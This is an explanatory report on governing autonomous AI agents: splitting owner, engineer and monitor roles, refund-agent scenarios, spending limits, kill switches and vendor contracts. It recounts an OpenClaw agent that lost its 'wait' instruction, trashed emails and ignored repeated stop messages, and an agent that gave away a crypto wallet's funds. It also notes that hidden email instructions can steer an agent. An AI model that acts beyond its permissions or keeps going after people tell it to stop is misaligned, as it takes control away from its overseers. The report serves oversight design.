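Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. An AI model can take in only so much text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, software compresses the older part in a step called compaction. Yue says compaction lost her instruction to wait, and Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop in three different ways, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

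Accounts of the damage differ. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying that the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. According to Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, the agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of them. An agent's report on its own conduct is weak evidence, but this one fits the commands in Yue's screenshots. People can usually recover email from the trash, so she may not have lost much for good.

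Yue did the objective owner's job reasonably well, since her instruction was clear. As monitor, she noticed the problem while it was happening. Her main failure was as engineer. She had let the agent delete email, relied on a chat instruction to prevent it, and had no reliable way to stop the agent from her phone. *Lost in Compaction*, a study of instructions like hers, found that compaction software kept only 17% of them on average. But compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

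A second person monitoring the agent from another phone would have sent the same useless messages. Before Yue moved on to her real inbox, a second engineer might have helped by asking what would physically prevent the agent from deleting anything. But Yue could have set up the best safeguard herself, by giving the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it.

Yue's stop messages may have failed because of their wording. Readers told her that OpenClaw already had a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added two of her three messages, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", to the phrases that halt the agent, without mentioning her case. The program still looks for set phrases, so a frightened user may have to guess the right one.

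### Which roles to combine

An organisation with two people available can separate one role from the other two, and it should usually separate the monitor's. The three possible pairings, from most to least dangerous, are:

1. **Objective owner and monitor.** This person has reasons not to look for trouble and not to stop the agent when they find it. Better tests don't solve this, because the same person decides whether to act on the results. The Robodebt scheme ran for years this way.
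2. **Engineer and monitor.** This person will probably repeat their own misreadings when they check the work, and may be able to alter the logs. But the objective owner can still see complaints and refund totals, and somebody else can write the test claims.
3. **Objective owner and engineer.** This person may change the agent's purpose while thinking of it as a technical adjustment. A separate monitor can still notice the result, halt the agent and ask to see the written policy. The combination also has a benefit, since the person who sets the objectives knows what the system can do.

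No study has compared the pairings, so this order is a judgement, and it can change with the circumstances. For example, a dishonest engineer who both builds and monitors a payment agent could send money to a friend and delete the record. In that case, combining building and monitoring is the worst of the three pairings unless someone else keeps the logs.

### A company of 200 and a start-up of five

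Suppose one retailer has 200 employees and its refund agent handles 300 messages a day. Another has five: a founder, an engineer, a customer service worker and two people who buy and ship the goods. Its agent handles 40 messages a day. They could divide the work like this:

| Job | Company of 200 | Start-up of five | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets refund policy | The head of sales; the head of finance countersigns changes | The founder; one of the buyers countersigns changes | A dated version of the specification, with the reason for each change |
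| Samples decisions | A quality manager who reports to the chief operating officer; a student reads fifty conversations a week and she rereads ten | The customer service worker reads twenty a week; an outside accountant rereads some every quarter | A verdict on each conversation, written before the reader sees what the agent did |
| Can stop the agent | The quality manager, her deputy, the engineer on duty and customer service staff | Any of the five | Who stopped it, when and why |
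| May restart it | The head of sales and the quality manager together, once the engineer has explained the cause | The founder and the customer service worker together, once the engineer has explained the cause | The explanation, with both names |
| Changes its instructions | The engineer, after a colleague's review | The engineer, after the founder has compared replies from before and after | The old and new text, and the line of the specification behind the change |

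Reading twenty conversations a week takes the customer service worker an hour, at three minutes each. The founder can dismiss her, which weakens her as a monitor, so the accountant should get her notes directly from her and choose which conversations to reread. The start-up's engineer has no colleague who can review code, so the founder judges the agent's replies instead. This check will miss some technical faults, but it covers the changes that matter most to customers.

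### One bad week

Both retailers use the same vendor. On Monday night the vendor replaces the underlying model without telling anyone. The new model is more likely to pay claims that have no photograph, and refunds rise by about 40%.

The larger company normally pays 100 refunds a day. If claims arrive independently, the daily count typically varies by about 10, the square root of its average. On Tuesday the agent pays 140 refunds. The increase of 40 is four times the typical variation, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The company's alarm, set at 130, goes off that evening, and the quality manager's deputy cuts the agent off from the payment system for the night.

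On Wednesday morning the engineer runs the hundred invented complaints and finds that the agent now pays most claims without photographs. The vendor confirms the update and still offers the old version, so the engineer restores it. The head of sales and the quality manager restart the agent at noon with a $50 limit. On Thursday the head of sales decides that customers may keep the 40 extra refunds, which cost $2,400 at $60 each. If she thinks the looser rule won the company some goodwill, she can adopt it, but she has to write it into the specification and get the head of finance to sign.

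The company would have found the problem sooner, by Tuesday morning, if it had run the invented complaints automatically every night. Iyer recommends that teams actively detect changes instead of relying on a record of them, because a vendor's update may never appear in the customer's records.

The start-up normally pays 12 refunds a day, and on Tuesday it pays 17. A count that high comes up by chance about one day in ten, so an alarm set to catch it would give frequent false alarms. Nobody notices a problem until Thursday evening, when the customer service worker reads her twenty conversations, finds four refunds without the required photograph and stops the agent. The engineer is travelling, so she answers the messages herself on Friday. The founder wants the agent back for a weekend sale but can't restart it without her. On Saturday the engineer returns and sets the payment system to hold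 any claim without a photograph, and the founder and the customer service worker agree to restart the agent.

The start-up took two days longer to notice but lost only $900, from five extra refunds a day for three days. A small business can often tolerate slower detection, because less money moves each day and people can take over the agent's work. But being small doesn't reduce the harm to an individual, such as a customer whose account the agent wrongly closes.

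### Safeguards that replace a colleague

Compensating controls can do part of an absent colleague's job, but each leaves a gap.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve changes to objectives | One person loosening a rule for their own convenience | Drift that nobody proposed, and a second signer who doesn't read the change |
| Logs the engineer cannot edit | Altered or deleted records | Events that the log never recorded, or recorded wrongly |
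| Spending limits | Sudden large losses | Small overpayments, wrongly refused customers and a shift to store credit |
| Automatic expiry of the agent's permissions | An agent whose engineer has left | Anything that goes wrong before the expiry date, and renewal without testing |
| Rotating reviewers | One reviewer's loosened standards or friendship with the engineer | Assumptions that all the reviewers share |
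| Periodic outside review | Habits that everyone inside takes for granted, and pressure from the boss | Trouble between visits, and whatever the company keeps out of the sample |

Spending limits are probably the most worthwhile safeguard for a very small organisation, because they work when nobody is monitoring the system. Landymore describes an OpenAI researcher who gave an OpenClaw agent its own X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The researcher says he lost $450,000 when the agent gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. A limit on each transfer would have reduced that loss even if the agent had made the same mistake.

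The start-up can work out the most it could lose before anyone looks:

largest unnoticed loss = daily limit × days between checks

If the daily limit is $1,500 and somebody checks the total every three days, the agent can spend up to $4,500 between checks. Checking every day would reduce that to $1,500. The founder should hold the password for the limit, because an engineer who had it could raise the limit by accident. The formula doesn't count customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, since refusing them saves money, so only somebody who reads conversations or complaints will find them.

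The logs need a similar arrangement. The payment company can send its statements straight to the accountant, so that one record of every refund is outside the engineer's control. Tom's Hardware reported that some people who commented on Yue's case suggested using a second OpenClaw, instead of a colleague, to watch the first. That could catch some mistakes, but the second agent may lose its own instructions in compaction or miss the same things as the first.

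### When one person is enough

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do without a person's approval:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action does.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality:** how little time there is to decide, compared with the time a competent person needs.
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the acting model can check the result.
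- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can shape what the machine sees.

Ghanem allows full autonomy only when the harm is low, the action can be undone quickly and automatically, a good independent check exists and attackers have little influence. An action that fails one of these conditions can still run within limits a person has set beforehand. Reversibility matters most, because an error that can be undone need not do lasting harm.

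These criteria also help an organisation decide when one person may hold several roles. Ghanem did not design them for that and wants the accountable owner to be independent of the builders in every case, which a start-up of five can seldom manage. They are still useful here because a second person is most valuable when a mistake is serious, permanent and hard to detect.

| | Sorting messages into folders | Paying refunds up to $200 | Closing customers' accounts |
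|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | Low for each refund, higher in total | High for the customer |
| Reversibility | Easy | The retailer can pay a refused customer later, but can rarely recover money from a fraudster | The retailer can reopen the account, but the customer may have left |
| Time-criticality | Low | Low, since most customers can wait a day | Low, if the retailer can hold suspicious orders |
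| Verifiability | Easy | Easy for amounts, hard for fairness | Hard |
| Adversarial exposure | Some, with little to gain | High | High |
| Who is needed | One person may hold all three roles | A separate monitor, at least part-time | A separate monitor, and an employee who decides each case |

When an agent must act too fast for anyone to approve each action, the second person's job is to help choose the agent's limits beforehand.

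By these criteria, Yue could reasonably have run an agent by herself if it only suggested deletions. This was no longer reasonable once the agent had permission to delete, because it worked faster than she could respond and anyone could send her an email with hidden instructions for it. An organisation should therefore apply the criteria to each thing an agent may do, and apply them again whenever the agent gains a new permission.

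### A single owner for each system

Some governance models deliberately put one person in charge of each AI system. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "hourglass" model, in which requirements from law and society pass through the organisation's management to each system. An AI system owner oversees the system's development, deployment, operation and retirement. The owner also ensures that the organisation monitors the system's effects, sets alarm thresholds, assigns people to watch them, and starts corrective action when something goes wrong. A head of AI oversees all the systems, and an algorithm owner is accountable for each algorithm.

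Having a system owner appeals to a small organisation because nobody can assume that a problem belongs to somebody else. If the refund agent's engineer resigns, for example, the system owner has to find another. The owner doesn't have to do everything personally, since most of the duties are to make sure the organisation does the work.

The model's weakness is that it doesn't require the people who monitor the system to be independent of its owner. Mäntymäki and colleagues have management set the organisation's values and risk tolerance, which limits what the owner may decide. But the owner still judges whether the system respects those limits, and has to correct it if it doesn't. An owner whose bonus depends on the system has the same reasons to delay correcting it as the head of sales.

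The start-up could make its founder the system owner and still follow the allocation above. It would only have to add that the customer service worker can stop the agent without the founder's consent and that the founder can't restart it alone. It could also skip many of the model's more than 60 tasks. Mäntymäki and colleagues tested the model with a large Finnish financial company, which has more people to share the work.

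### When a vendor runs the agent

Most small organisations will rent an agent instead of building one, which splits the roles between two companies. The vendor does most of the engineering and supplies default objectives, while the retailer adds its own policy and settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, describes an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. Neither can fully see or control the other's part. For example, the retailer wants leniency for long-standing customers, but the vendor doesn't know this and the retailer can't inspect the model that is supposed to provide it.

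Renting can also remove the last resort that saved Yue, who owned the computer the program ran on and could shut the program down there. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to do this for four others that act autonomously, including two business platforms, HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the agent from service, and a monitor who has to stop every agent to stop one will hesitate.

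The retailer can avoid this problem by putting its switch in a system it controls. If the agent pays refunds with a password from the payment company, the retailer can cancel that password at any hour without asking the vendor. The agent may still promise refunds to customers, as Air Canada's chatbot did, so the retailer also needs to be able to remove the chat window from its website. It should test both switches before launch.

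In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to work out the limits of their "unilateral reach", which is what they can control without anyone else's cooperation. The retailer can control its payments, website and written policy, but not the vendor's model updates or the AI agents that customers may use to claim refunds.

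Beyond that point the retailer depends on its contract. It should ask for notice before the vendor changes the model, time to stay on the old version, a copy of the logs, and an emergency contact who answers at weekends. A five-person start-up has little bargaining power and may get none of these. If so, it can run its invented complaints every night, keep its spending limit low, and choose a vendor whose agent it can stop individually.

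The contract should also settle who investigates and who pays when something goes wrong. Ahmed quotes Crawford, who uses "accountability laundering" to describe how companies excuse themselves by saying "the algorithm did it". When two companies are involved, each can also blame the other. The customer with the cracked kettle has no contract with the vendor, so the retailer should name one employee who must answer to the customer first and then pursue the vendor.
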